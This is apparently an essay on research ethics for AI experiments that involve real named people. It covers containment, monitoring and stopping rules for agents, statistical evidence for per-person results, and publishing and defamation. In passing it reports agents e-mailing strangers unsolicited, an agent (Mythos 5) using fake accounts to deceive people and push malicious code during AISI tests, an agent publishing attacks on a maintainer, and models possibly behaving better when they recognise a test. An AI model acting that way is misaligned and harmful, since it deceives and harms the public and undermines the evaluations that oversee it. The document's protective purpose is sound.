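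After the complaints, the AI Village team relied instead on telling its agents not to send unsolicited e-mails, and Binksmith reported that they were complying so far. Willison first thought it would be better to remove the agents' e-mail accounts, but then realised that an agent with free use of a browser could open another one. Researchers should therefore both restrict the connection and give the instruction. AISI now advises that containment should not depend on a model complying with its limits.

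Some projects need contact with real people. Binksmith wants to learn how well agents can run a shop or organise an event, which is hard to do without writing to anyone. A person could approve each message before it goes out. At two minutes per message, AI Village's 300 e-mails would have taken ten hours over two weeks, which is manageable. The project could also write only to people who have signed up. The agents themselves started building a prototype of an opt-in platform after van Rossum and another programmer complained, according to an AI Village summary quoted in It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*.

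### E-mail addresses that may turn out to be real

If an experiment needs e-mail addresses for invented people, researchers should use domains reserved for examples and tests whenever possible. Internet standards reserve several, including example.com and any name ending in ".test" or ".invalid". Nobody can register these domains, so an address such as john.miller@example.com can't belong to a real John Miller.

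However, a model may recognise a reserved address as a placeholder and suspect a test. Researchers who need a more convincing address can register their own domain and have all its mail delivered to an inbox they control, so that only they receive anything an agent sends there.

Neither solution works if the experiment needs an address at a real employer, like the work addresses that Zhong and colleagues constructed. Many organisations use a predictable address format, so a constructed address may belong to the named person or to someone else with the same name. Even if no one has that address, some organisations forward mail for unknown addresses to a member of staff.

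Most of AI Village's 300 e-mails failed because the agents had made up the addresses, but Tekofsky reports that a few dozen still reached someone. Researchers should therefore treat every work address they make up as real and use it only when the agent has no way to send anything. They shouldn't check an address by sending a test message, since that could cause the contact they are trying to avoid.

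### Live monitoring and a stopping rule

Someone also needs to watch the model in case the restrictions fail. AI Village showed its agents' work online, yet three programmers received e-mails within half an hour and nobody intervened. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to keep a blog about its work so that he or she could read that instead of getting messages. In both cases the information was available, but nobody had to check it before the agent acted. A monitoring system should hold back any message, post or new account until a person has looked at it.

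Researchers should write a stopping rule before the first run, when they have no results to lose. It could require them to stop all runs as soon as an agent contacts someone outside the study, publishes anything about a real person, or opens an account to do either. Stopping only the run that caused the problem may not be enough. In AISI's tests, one agent left behind accounts that later agents found and used.

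The rule should name someone who can stop the experiment without asking permission, including at night and at weekends if the agents run then. It should also require the team, at a minimum, to find the cause, fix it, and tell the people affected before restarting the work.

### Complaints and notification

Shambaugh had nobody to complain to while the agent's owner remained unknown. The e-mail Pike received gave the project's web address, but its signature began with "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw people blame Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. Disclosing that the sender is an AI doesn't solve this, because a recipient also needs to know who is responsible. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier describes an agent that introduced itself as an AI and said its rules forbade it to claim to be human or to use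 its operator's identity.

Every message an agent sends and every account it uses should give a researcher's name and e-mail address, and a person should read the replies. Studies that block all outgoing messages still need a contact on their website, in case a message gets through or a named person hears about the study from someone else.

After an incident, researchers should write individually to everyone the agent contacted or wrote about. The notice should explain that an AI was responsible, which accounts and claims were false, what information the agent gathered about the recipient, and what the researchers plan to publish. If the agent sent files, researchers should immediately warn recipients not to open them, without waiting for the investigation to finish. Contact may also have made some recipients human subjects, so a university team should tell its ethics board.

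Researchers should save a full record before they delete anything. AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left online, which keeps people from coming across malicious code. Shambaugh, by contrast, asked GitHub not to delete MJ Rathbun's account, because he wanted a public record of what had happened to him. If a post is only insulting, researchers should ask the person it attacks whether to take it down.

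### How much realism is lost

The best argument against strict containment is that it may hide the behaviour researchers most need to know about. AISI allowed open internet access because real attackers have it. The incident revealed sustained deception of real people that AISI had not anticipated, and a sealed test with no real people might have missed it.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because their training had improved or because they were more aware of being evaluated. If greater awareness explains the difference, an obviously artificial environment could make a dangerous model look safe.

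Even with open internet access, AISI could not say how far Mythos 5 had treated its surroundings as fictional. The institute had exposed real people to the agent without being sure that the test seemed realistic to the model.

Most experiments on named people would lose much less from containment than AISI's would. They usually test what a model does when it sees a name, and researchers can observe this once the agent has written the message and tried to send it. Containment only stops them from seeing what would have happened after the message was delivered. If that matters, volunteers can receive the messages, although they may be more suspicious than people who don't expect them.

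Containment is therefore worth its drawbacks in nearly all of these studies. Researchers who still want to let an agent reach people without their consent should have to show an independent reviewer why they could not answer their question with recorded messages or volunteers. They should not rely on a stranger like Demir to notice when something goes wrong.

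## How strong the evidence must be before it is tied to a person

Results about named individuals need stronger evidence than group averages. If a study wrongly reports that a model distrusts one named researcher, that person may have to live with the claim long after it is corrected. Other researchers can correct a false report that a model is less confident with AI researchers in general, and nobody in particular is much worse off. Yet the evidence about individuals is usually weaker, because each result rests on a small part of the data.

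### Askell's five points

Zhong and colleagues publish estimates of the noise in their own results, so readers can check how unusual each person's result is. The model answered each item only once per identity, so a second run would have given a slightly different average. For stated confidence, this sampling noise has a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points. Ordinary users also differ a little from one another once the noise is removed, with a standard deviation of 0.44 points. Two independent sources of variation combine like this:

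√(0.45² + 0.44²) ≈ 0.63

With a standard deviation of 0.63 points, about 95% of ordinary users should fall within 1.3 points of the average. Amanda Askell's shift was 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The result also held in repeated runs. The 5.0-point fall is the average of 5.49 with the work address the researchers constructed for her and 4.53 with an address she had published. With reasoning switched off, the falls were 5.02 and 4.84.

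Few individual results are this clear. For the well-known AI figures as a group, there is solid evidence that the model's estimated chance of solving exam questions fell by an average of 1.5 points. But noise and ordinary variation on that task have a combined standard deviation of about 1.25 points, so someone with the average shift would be only 1.2 standard deviations from an ordinary user. It would therefore be reckless to attribute the group result to most of the people in the group.

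### Less suspicion for Askell, more for Bender

The suspicion results are much noisier. The researchers measured suspicion by how often the model withheld the benefit of the doubt from a borderline request, for instance by refusing it or questioning the user's motives. Sampling noise is 2.77 points and ordinary variation is 1.04 points, which combine to about 2.96 points.

With the constructed address, Askell's requests met 3.3 points less suspicion than average, or 1.1 standard deviations. More than a quarter of ordinary users would differ from the average by at least that much. With her published address, the difference was 11 points, or 3.7 standard deviations. Zhong and colleagues report a difference of 7.3 points for her, which is the average of these two results, though only the second is striking.

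The noise in a difference between two runs is 2.77 × √2, or about 3.9 points, so the gap of nearly 8 points is only about two standard deviations, and chance could explain much of it. Perhaps the model also recognises the published address more easily, since it may have appeared in the training data, though the constructed address had the slightly larger effect in the confidence task.

The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the claims made for AI, received 14 points more suspicion than average. On the same scale, this is 4.7 standard deviations, which is hard to dismiss as noise. Her figure is the average of two conditions. If they differed as much as Askell's did, one would be about 18 points and the other about 10, and even the lower one would be 3.4 standard deviations above average. Averaging two runs also reduces noise, so the scale, if anything, understates how unusual her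 result is.

### 350 chances of a false alarm

A shift that looks unusual for one person is much less surprising when researchers have checked many people. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. The p-value is the probability of a shift at least that large if the model treated the person like any ordinary user. With 70 people and five outcomes, there are 350 tests. If no name had any effect, about 17 would still be significant.

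The number of comparisons can be much higher. Zhong and colleagues recorded 19 sets of results, including measures of how much the model reasoned. Someone who checked all 280 identities in all 19 sets would make 5,320 comparisons and could expect about 266 false alarms.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Zhong and colleagues used, deals with this by making the threshold depend on how many tests there are. It works in four steps:

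1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one its own threshold, which is its position in the list, divided by the number of tests, times 5%.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is no higher than its threshold.
4. Count that result and everything above it as findings.

Here is an invented example with five people.

| Person | p-value | Threshold | At or below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
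| A | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| B | 0.022 | 0.02 | No |
| C | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| D | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| E | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

C is the last to pass, so A, B and C all count, even though B missed its own threshold. Without the correction, D would have counted too.

This method limits the false discovery rate, the average share of reported findings that are false. The limit applies to the list as a whole, so it doesn't cap the chance that the finding about a particular person is false. Researchers who name 20 people at a 5% rate should expect up to one of them to be on the list by chance, and they can't tell which.

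The stricter Bonferroni correction limits the chance of making even one false claim by dividing 5% by the number of tests. With 350 tests, a result needs a p-value below about 0.00014, or roughly 3.8 standard deviations. Askell's confidence result passes easily, and Bender's suspicion result also passes. Askell's suspicion result, 7.3 points less, fails at 2.5 standard deviations. It would still fail, at about 3.3 standard deviations, after allowing for the lower noise in an average of two runs.

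No statistical correction accounts for choices researchers make before they start counting. Zhong and colleagues disclose that they chose models that had shown some of the largest effects in a pilot, and that they kept Askell's constructed address partly because it had produced a bigger effect than her likely real one. The main run used new responses, so choosing based on the pilot can't have created an eight-standard-deviation result, but it may have made the effect look more typical than it is.

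### First place on one model, 45th on another

Rankings attract attention, but they are less reliable than the scores behind them. Zhong and colleagues ranked all 280 identities by how far each one moved the model from its usual behaviour, and Askell came first. To calculate this, they divided each shift by the standard deviation among ordinary users, then averaged the absolute values across the five outcomes.

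The score ignores plus and minus signs, so unusual trust and unusual distrust raise a person's rank equally. Random variation also doesn't cancel out, so someone whom the model treats as entirely ordinary would still score about 0.8. The order in the middle of the list therefore means very little.

When the researchers repeated the experiment on GLM-5.2, Eliezer Yudkowsky came first with a score of 3.41 and Askell came 45th. "Angel Diaz", an invented person with an address at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, came second with 2.40. Diaz has no work for the model to recognise, and noise alone would seldom produce such a high score, so the employer probably contributed. The same identity came 37th on Claude.

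The two rankings are not strictly comparable, because the GLM-5.2 run used four outcomes and did not use Claude Code. But a reader who saw only one of them would draw the wrong conclusion about Askell. The group result was much more consistent, with identities from AI safety taking eight of the top ten places on both models.

Researchers can calculate a range for a rank just as they can for a score. In an example from *csranks* (2024), a guide to software that does this, the United Kingdom ranks 13th in an international comparison of maths results, but the 95% range for its true rank is 7th to 23rd.

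A better solution may be to avoid exact ranks. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, faced a similar problem with companies. They had sent about 84,000 fictitious job applications, with distinctively Black or white names, to large American employers, and wanted to report how 97 of them compared. They treated each pair of companies as a bet. Putting the pair in the right order earns λ points, the wrong order costs one point, and calling it a tie earns nothing. If π is the probability that the first company discriminates more, ranking it as worse is worthwhile only when

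λπ − (1 − π) > 0, which means π > 1 ÷ (1 + λ)

Kline and colleagues weighted a wrong ordering four times as heavily as a correct one (λ = 0.25), so they needed 80% confidence to give two companies different grades. Their preferred version sorted all 97 companies into four grades, and they expected about 5% of pairs to be in the wrong order. They planned to release the companies' names only after peer review.

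Individuals deserve at least as much caution as Fortune 500 companies. A study of names could grade each person as "less than ordinary users", "no clear difference" or "more than ordinary users", and most people would rightly get the middle grade.

### Results that belong to someone else

Researchers who run statistical tests assume that they have measured the right person, but this assumption can be wrong. In Żatuchin's study of estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers, some answers about Warsaw, Dublin and Amsterdam recommended people or businesses in Warsaw, Indiana; Dublin, Ohio; and Amsterdam, New York. Removing them cut the share of Irish answers that named a professional from 28.3% to 22.9%.

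Many firms are also named after their owners. Of the names that the software detected as people, 13.3% were firms, and in Ireland the figure was 47.8%. An answer that recommends "John Murphy" could refer to the man or the agency, and the text often doesn't show which.

Models named one car salesperson in the Baltic states in 19 answers, but the software that compared answers with Żatuchin's list counted none of them because it could not match names beginning with an accented capital. Correcting the error made this person one of the most-recommended people on the list, although it raised the share of answers about Baltic car dealers that matched the list only modestly, from 16.2% to 19.6%. The software also missed all 67 Dutch names with a lower-case particle, such as "van" or "de".

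A group average can be a result about one or two people. Models named a professional in 11.4% of answers about Irish insurance, but that figure is based on two experts, one of whom appeared in 15 of the 140 answers. Żatuchin acknowledges that the figure is "a statement about them".

Żatuchin also shows how easy it is to overestimate the amount of evidence. Answers to the same question tend to be alike, and after adjusting for this, Żatuchin estimates that the study's 2,400 answers are equivalent to about 407 independent ones. A researcher who asks one question about a senator 500 times learns a lot about how the model answers that question, but rather little about how it treats the senator overall.

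Experiments that supply the name can go wrong in similar ways. In Zhong and colleagues' recall test, Claude hedged about some celebrities, writing "if you happen to be *the* Nico Rosberg". If the model takes the user for a namesake, the result doesn't show how it treats the racing driver.

### What heart surgeons learned about naming outliers

British medicine has years of experience with noisy statistics about named people. NHS England began publishing death rates for individual surgeons in June 2013. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* recounts that critics doubted surgeons performed particular operations often enough for anyone to identify bad surgeons reliably.

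The British Cardiovascular Society's *Maintaining Good Clinical Practice* (2019) set two thresholds for heart specialists. Survival figures two standard deviations below the mean triggered an alert. The hospital then reviewed the doctor's work but kept the alert private, partly because many alerts were false. At three standard deviations, the doctor's name became public, but only after a further check of the data. The society warned that public identification would have "a profound impact" on the doctor.

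The UK no longer publishes outcomes for individual heart surgeons and instead reports them by hospital unit, according to *Unit and Outcome Data*, a page from the surgeons' professional society, SCTS. The society also tells hospital managers to expect false alerts, because the audit involves so many analyses.

Hospitals get a chance to respond before publication. Under HQIP's *NCAPOP Outlier Guidance* (2025), which covers national clinical audits in England and Wales, the audit team first checks its own data, then informs the hospital, which has 25 working days to point out errors or explain the result. According to the guidance, an audit may need to withhold names the first time it runs such an analysis. HQIP's *What are outliers?* uses the term "persistent outlier" only for a hospital trust that exceeds three standard deviations on the same measure in two successive years.

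There is even less reason to publish Askell's score under her name on weak evidence than to publish a surgeon's death rate that way, because the death rate measures something about the surgeon's patients, while her score measures only software.

### A proposed threshold for claims about individuals

No research body appears to have set a standard of evidence for results like these. The following threshold is a proposal. Before researchers publish a claim about a named person, they should first read enough responses to confirm that the model had the right person in mind. The claim should then pass four tests:

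1. **Correction.** It survives a correction for every person and outcome the team examined, including those left out of the paper. The Bonferroni correction is the better choice unless the person has agreed to publication.
2. **Repetition.** It reappears in a new set of responses. The paper should give the new estimate, because the largest results in a first run tend to be partly luck.
3. **A second model.** It appears in a model from another company. If it doesn't, the claim should be limited to the model that showed it.
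4. **Varied wording.** It survives changes to the task and to the way the prompt identifies the person.

The last test matters because a change in wording can remove an effect. In the grading task, Zhong and colleagues found that the gap between well-known AI figures and ordinary users closed under three of four detailed marking schemes written by other models.

The table applies the tests to three results from their study.

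| Result | Correction | Repetition | Second model | Varied wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askell, lower confidence | Passes | Similar in four runs | Lower in 22 of 24 models | Similar with both addresses |
| Askell, less suspicion | Fails | Two runs far apart | Not significant on GLM-5.2 | Depends on the address |
| Bender, more suspicion | Passes | Quoted only as an average | Not significant on GLM-5.2 | Quoted only as an average |

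Only the first is ready to publish with a name attached. Bender's result is probably real for Claude Sonnet 5, but it needs a repeat run. Nothing so far supports a claim about AI models in general.

One objection is that a strict threshold could hide real favouritism. If a model were slightly more obliging to the head of the company that made it, the public would want to know, but such a small effect might never pass the threshold. Researchers can meet much of this objection by collecting more data on fewer people. With 400 borderline requests per person instead of 100, the sampling noise in suspicion would halve to about 1.4 points, and the combined figure would fall to 1.7. A true shift of 7.3 points for Askell would then be 4.2 standard deviations from the average and would pass. A true shift of 3.3 points would be only 1.9 standard deviations away, and even unlimited data would raise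 that to just 3.2, because ordinary users also differ from one another.

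## Publishing results about named people

Researchers with strong evidence about a person still have to decide whether to publish the name. Claude's lower confidence with Askell was the only result that met the proposed threshold. Once published, that result can keep appearing in searches for her name long after people stop using Claude Sonnet 5.

The table lists four ways to publish an experiment, from the least exposing to the most.

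| What the paper prints | Who may suffer | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | Almost nobody, unless a group is very small | Whether a few people produced the average |
| Individual results under codes | Anyone readers can recognise from the details | Whether each result belongs to the right person |
| Names of people who agreed | Those people | Whether people who refused would have had similar results |
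| Names of people who did not agree | Everyone on the list | Very little |

### Three studies, three decisions

Pipal and colleagues share only aggregate results for the most sensitive part of their study. A research assistant looked up 300 political scientists and recorded the race and gender each appeared to have. The researchers then checked how often models and older software inferred the same race and gender from the names. A public list would have put a stranger's guess about each scholar's race next to their name. The team plans to release individual records for the North Carolina voters, with direct identifiers removed.

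Withholding the list of scholars makes the results for them harder to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the assistant on race for 89.5% of the 153 scholars both had classified, and outsiders can't look up which was right about the other 16. A second person coded 75 of the scholars and agreed with the assistant on 86.7% of the race labels, which gives readers some idea of how reliable the labels are. Withholding the list was still the right decision, because a claim about software accuracy doesn't depend on any particular scholar.

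Żatuchin replaced people's names with codes and published the questions, the totals and the software that detects names. Anyone can ask the models the same questions, though the answers will probably have changed. Errors in matching names are harder for outsiders to find. They have only the codes, so they could not have done the search for real names that led Żatuchin to the car salesperson the software had missed. The paper partly makes up for this by reporting an audit of 160 detected names, of which 155 were correct.

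Zhong and colleagues printed names because "identity-specific concentration is central to the finding", meaning that a few people accounted for the largest effects. This is a good reason to test real individuals, but the researchers could have shown the concentration without naming anyone. After they removed sampling noise, the shifts in stated confidence had a standard deviation of 1.54 percentage points among the well-known AI figures and 0.44 among ordinary users. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but all of the top five.

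Readers trying to explain the effect need to know that the top-ranked person leads the training of Claude's character, and publishing the name lets another team test it on a new model. These are good reasons to name one or two people, preferably with their consent, but they don't justify the sortable ranking on the study's web page, where visitors can look up people whose positions may be mostly noise.

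### Codes that readers can break

Replacing a person's name with a code does not hide their identity if the paper also includes a description that fits only them. For example, calling Askell "Researcher 12" would achieve little if the paper also gave her job.

Publishing the list of people tested can also reveal whom the codes refer to. With 70 names and about 100 questions per name, someone could repeat one of the tasks with about 7,000 requests and see which name produced the unusual result. Researchers who rely on codes should keep the list private or leave out the most extreme individual results.

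Researchers should also try to identify the people behind their own codes. Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, examined 22 research reports whose authors had tried to hide which Reddit messages they were using. Reagle searched for phrases from each report and found original messages for all three reports with exact quotes and for 11 of the 19 whose authors said they had reworded the messages. One team had added a single adjective to a 20-word phrase. Another had tested its rewording before publication, and Reagle could not find any of its eight sources.

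When an entry replaces a person's name with a code, an experimenter can check whether the person is still identifiable by searching for the entry's details, first with a search engine and then with a few AI models that have web search. If any of these searches turns up the right person, the entry needs less detail.

### What readers may conclude about the person

When a model favours someone, readers may suspect that the person influenced it. Askell's job is to shape Claude's character, so a reader who learns that Claude treated her requests with less suspicion could easily think she had taught it to. Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that anyone on their list sought special treatment. But they also write that reduced suspicion of particular people "can be read as a mild form of secret loyalty", a term for a model that advances someone's interests without disclosing it. They add that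 AI companies are unlikely to have trained this deliberately, but a reader who remembers only the phrase "secret loyalty" may think less of Askell.

Readers may see a model's suspicion of someone as evidence of that person's bad character. Claude showed more suspicion toward Emily Bender than average and gave her substantive help with borderline requests 13 percentage points less often. Some readers may assume that she did something to deserve this, and others that Anthropic punishes its critics, but the experiment supports neither conclusion.

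Some people could lose out even if readers understand the results perfectly. If a model behaves unusually with a certain safety researcher, an employer might prefer to have its tests run by someone the model doesn't recognise. That would be a reasonable response, but the researcher would lose the work.

### Whether a disclaimer helps

Zhong and colleagues write that their effects "say nothing about the individuals named". This is right about people's character and conduct but slightly too strong if taken literally, because the effects presumably depend on what those people have written and what others have written about them. It would be more accurate to tell readers that the results don't show that anyone caused or deserved the model's treatment of them.

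The disclaimer is also in the wrong place, because many readers will never reach it. The study's opening paragraph names two researchers, but the disclaimer comes in the discussion near the end, with a longer version in an appendix.

Press coverage can spread the names beyond a paper's own readers. Eight days after the study came out, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 published *面对对齐研究者，Claude会心虚* (2026), whose title means roughly "Claude Gets Nervous Around Alignment Researchers". The article gives the scores of the top five people and the figures for Bender. The outlet did well to make the headline about Claude rather than any of them, and to warn in a subheading that the ranking changes with the model.

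A limited search found no public response from Askell, Bender or anyone else on the list. This doesn't mean they approve, since they may not have seen the study or may not want to draw more attention to it.

The search also found no test of whether this kind of disclaimer works. The "belief echoes" that can outlast a correction are a reason to doubt that it does. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing readers a result about an invented scientist, with the disclaimer in the same sentence as the result, at the end, or left out, and asking how much they trust the scientist. Until someone does, a disclaimer is worth including but is a poor substitute for leaving out the name.

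### Could the results influence later models?

A model trained on articles about this study might learn to associate Bender's name with suspicion. This is conjecture, and the search found no evidence that it has happened. It is plausible because Zhong and colleagues think the original effects came from training data, and they have posted 673,894 transcripts online. But one study is a tiny part of a model's training data, and a model trained on descriptions of an unfair bias might become less likely to show it.

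Researchers could test this more cleanly by training two copies of a small open model, one of them on articles about an invented critic whom other models supposedly distrust. Comparing models from before and after August 2026 would not settle the question, since they differ in many other ways. Meanwhile, researchers can easily put transcripts in a password-protected archive and include a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters that helps developers find the files and exclude them from training data.

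### Reprinting a model's false statement

Publishing an accurate score may embarrass someone, but it is unlikely to be defamatory, because defamation generally involves a false statement that damages a person's reputation. The legal risk is greater when researchers reprint false model output about a person, such as a made-up criminal conviction.

Attributing a defamatory statement to the model doesn't automatically protect researchers who publish it. The law firm Benesch notes that people who repeat a defamatory statement can be liable, as well as those who first published it. English law has a similar "repetition rule", under which someone who repeats an allegation usually has to defend it as if it were their own. Courts consider context, so writing "the model falsely claimed" is much safer than quoting the statement without comment.

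The best-known case about a chatbot's false statement is *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it wrongly told him that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl established within 90 minutes that this was false. Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*.

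Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) describes the judge's three grounds. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. The second was fault, because Walters had proved neither negligence nor "actual malice", as *OpenAI Wins Defamation Case Over ChatGPT’s Invented Allegations* reports. The third concerned damages.

In the United States, public figures who sue for defamation must prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Private individuals usually need to prove only negligence. The actual malice rule protects honest mistakes about public figures, so it offers less protection to researchers who reprint a claim because they know it is false. They have to rely on telling readers plainly that it is false. Researchers who post thousands of transcripts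 without reading them may not know what is in them, but a private individual could argue that failing to check was negligent.

The main differences in England and Wales are as follows.

| Question | United States | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove whether the statement is true? | Usually the person suing, if the subject is of public concern | Usually the publisher |
| Must the person suing prove fault? | Yes, and public figures must prove more | No, though some defences depend on how the publisher behaved |
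| How much harm is necessary? | Depends on the state and the type of statement | Serious harm to reputation, actual or likely |
| Is there special protection for academic work? | No general rule | Yes, for peer-reviewed journal articles published without malice |

The English protection for academic work would not cover a blog post or a preprint that no journal has reviewed, and AI researchers publish many of their results in these forms. Tedone (2026) suggests in *AI one year on* that someone in Walters's position would also struggle in England, because serious harm is hard to show when only one person saw the statement and didn't believe it. Serious harm is much easier to prove when a researcher publishes the same statement to thousands of readers.

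### Why a developer's victory may not protect a researcher

*Walters* gives researchers little reassurance. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the ruling offers only limited lessons because Walters's case was so weak. Goldman adds that a false output may be less likely to count as defamatory if the person who prompted the model knows that models invent things. Experimenters usually know this, but readers of their papers may not.

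Developers have had less success in later cases. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025, alleging that its chatbot Bard had made false statements about him, including accusations of sexual assault. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let his claims proceed (Claims Journal, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether Google is liable.

Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* describes another case, in which the company LTL LED is seeking over $100 million from Google. LTL LED says customers cancelled contracts after a Google AI tool falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company. A federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026.

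All three cases are against AI developers, whose defences don't transfer easily to researchers. According to Digital Watch's *Defamation risks emerge in Google AI chatbot lawsuit*, Google argued that the chatbot had not legally published the statements about Starbuck, that no identifiable audience relied on them, and that it had warned users. Researchers who put a statement in a paper have clearly published it, and they want people to read it. A developer might also try to shift responsibility to them. In its defence against Walters, OpenAI pointed out that its terms make users responsible for outputs, as Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* explains.

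Researchers can usually report a model's false claims about people without repeating them. For example, "The model invented criminal convictions for three of the 70 people" describes the error without linking anyone to an accusation. Reviewers who need to see the exact words can read them privately.

### Advance notice and a chance to reply

People should see a result about themselves before the public does. Researchers can send them the exact sentences that mention them, any table they appear in, and an explanation of what the score measures. An individual with no press office should have at least 25 working days to respond, the time hospitals get in English and Welsh clinical audits.

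The named person's reply may reveal a mistake, such as an outdated employer or confusion with someone with the same name. It may also persuade the researchers to leave out the name. If they keep it, they should offer to print a short response from the person next to the result. If a mid-career researcher objects to being named, the paper should normally identify them by a code or include their result only in the group average.

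Zhong and colleagues contacted nobody as part of the experiment, but they asked eight people to comment on a draft. So they could probably also have taken a few weeks to write to the handful of people the text discusses individually.

Other researchers have given people more of a say. Reagle interviewed the people who wrote ten of the reports and let them review how the paper described them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unwanted actions Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company notified each agency. It left all the organisations unnamed, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

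Anthropic acknowledges that it therefore gives less detail about each case. Readers have to trust its judgment that the incidents had little effect. The company also benefits from the lack of detail, because its own model caused the incidents. When anonymity protects the researchers as well as the people affected, an independent reviewer should see the full record.

### Wording the result

Reporting that "Claude distrusts Emily Bender" is misleading. A more careful version would be "Claude Sonnet 5 gave fewer borderline requests the benefit of the doubt when the prompt named Emily Bender than when it named an invented person." This version identifies the model and what the researchers changed, and makes clear that Bender did nothing.

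Even the word "suspicion" needs care. Zhong and colleagues counted every refusal as suspicion, but most readers will take the word to mean that Claude thought the user had bad intentions.

The carefully worded sentence should also appear in the abstract, the press release and any chart captions, because people often share these without the rest of the paper.

### Releasing transcripts

Public transcripts let outsiders check a study thoroughly. In Zhong and colleagues' study, another model judged whether each response was suspicious. A human checked only 25 of those judgments and agreed with 23. Someone who doubts the result for Bender can read the responses and judge for themselves.

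However, reading all 673,894 transcripts before releasing them would take about 11,200 hours at one minute each, or more than five years of full-time work. Researchers therefore have to decide which kinds of transcript are risky and concentrate on those.

Claude's answers when asked what it knew about its user are probably the riskiest results to publish. The researchers could publish the share of people Claude recognised and show the answers only to reviewers.

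The transcripts of the borderline requests are easier to anonymize. The judge saw the responses without any clues to the user's identity, so outsiders can check its judgments using the same version. Software can replace the names, addresses and folder names that the researchers inserted. It should then search for identifying details the model added, such as the title of a paper the person wrote. Finally, trying to identify people from a random sample of the transcripts would show whether this has worked.

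### Corrections and telling the developer

Mistakes can survive until late in a project. Of the web pages that models cited in Żatuchin's study, software had classified 87.2% as employers' websites because it used that category for any site it didn't recognise, including Reddit. This error produced the claim about employers' websites that Żatuchin later rejected. Because the paper names nobody, the mistake affected no individual before Żatuchin rejected the claim.

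When a correction affects a named person, the researchers should tell that person first and put a dated notice at the top of the original page. They should also correct the dataset and write to any outlet that repeated the result. A note on an English-language blog is unlikely to reach people who read about the study in Chinese. In some US states, a prompt correction can reduce the damages a publisher has to pay.

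Researchers should tell the developer about a result concerning a named person before publishing it, because usually only the developer can change the model. They should set the publication date in advance so that the developer can't delay an embarrassing finding. They should tell the named person before the developer, especially if the developer employs that person, as Anthropic employs Askell. Publishing which identities receive more help could also make impersonation easier, which is another reason to give the developer some time before publication.

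If the developer says it has fixed the problem, the researchers should repeat the test. Blocking a name may hide the behaviour without removing it, and can stop the person from getting ordinary help under their own name. If the effect has gone, the researchers should add the new result beside the old one, so that people who look up the name later see both.
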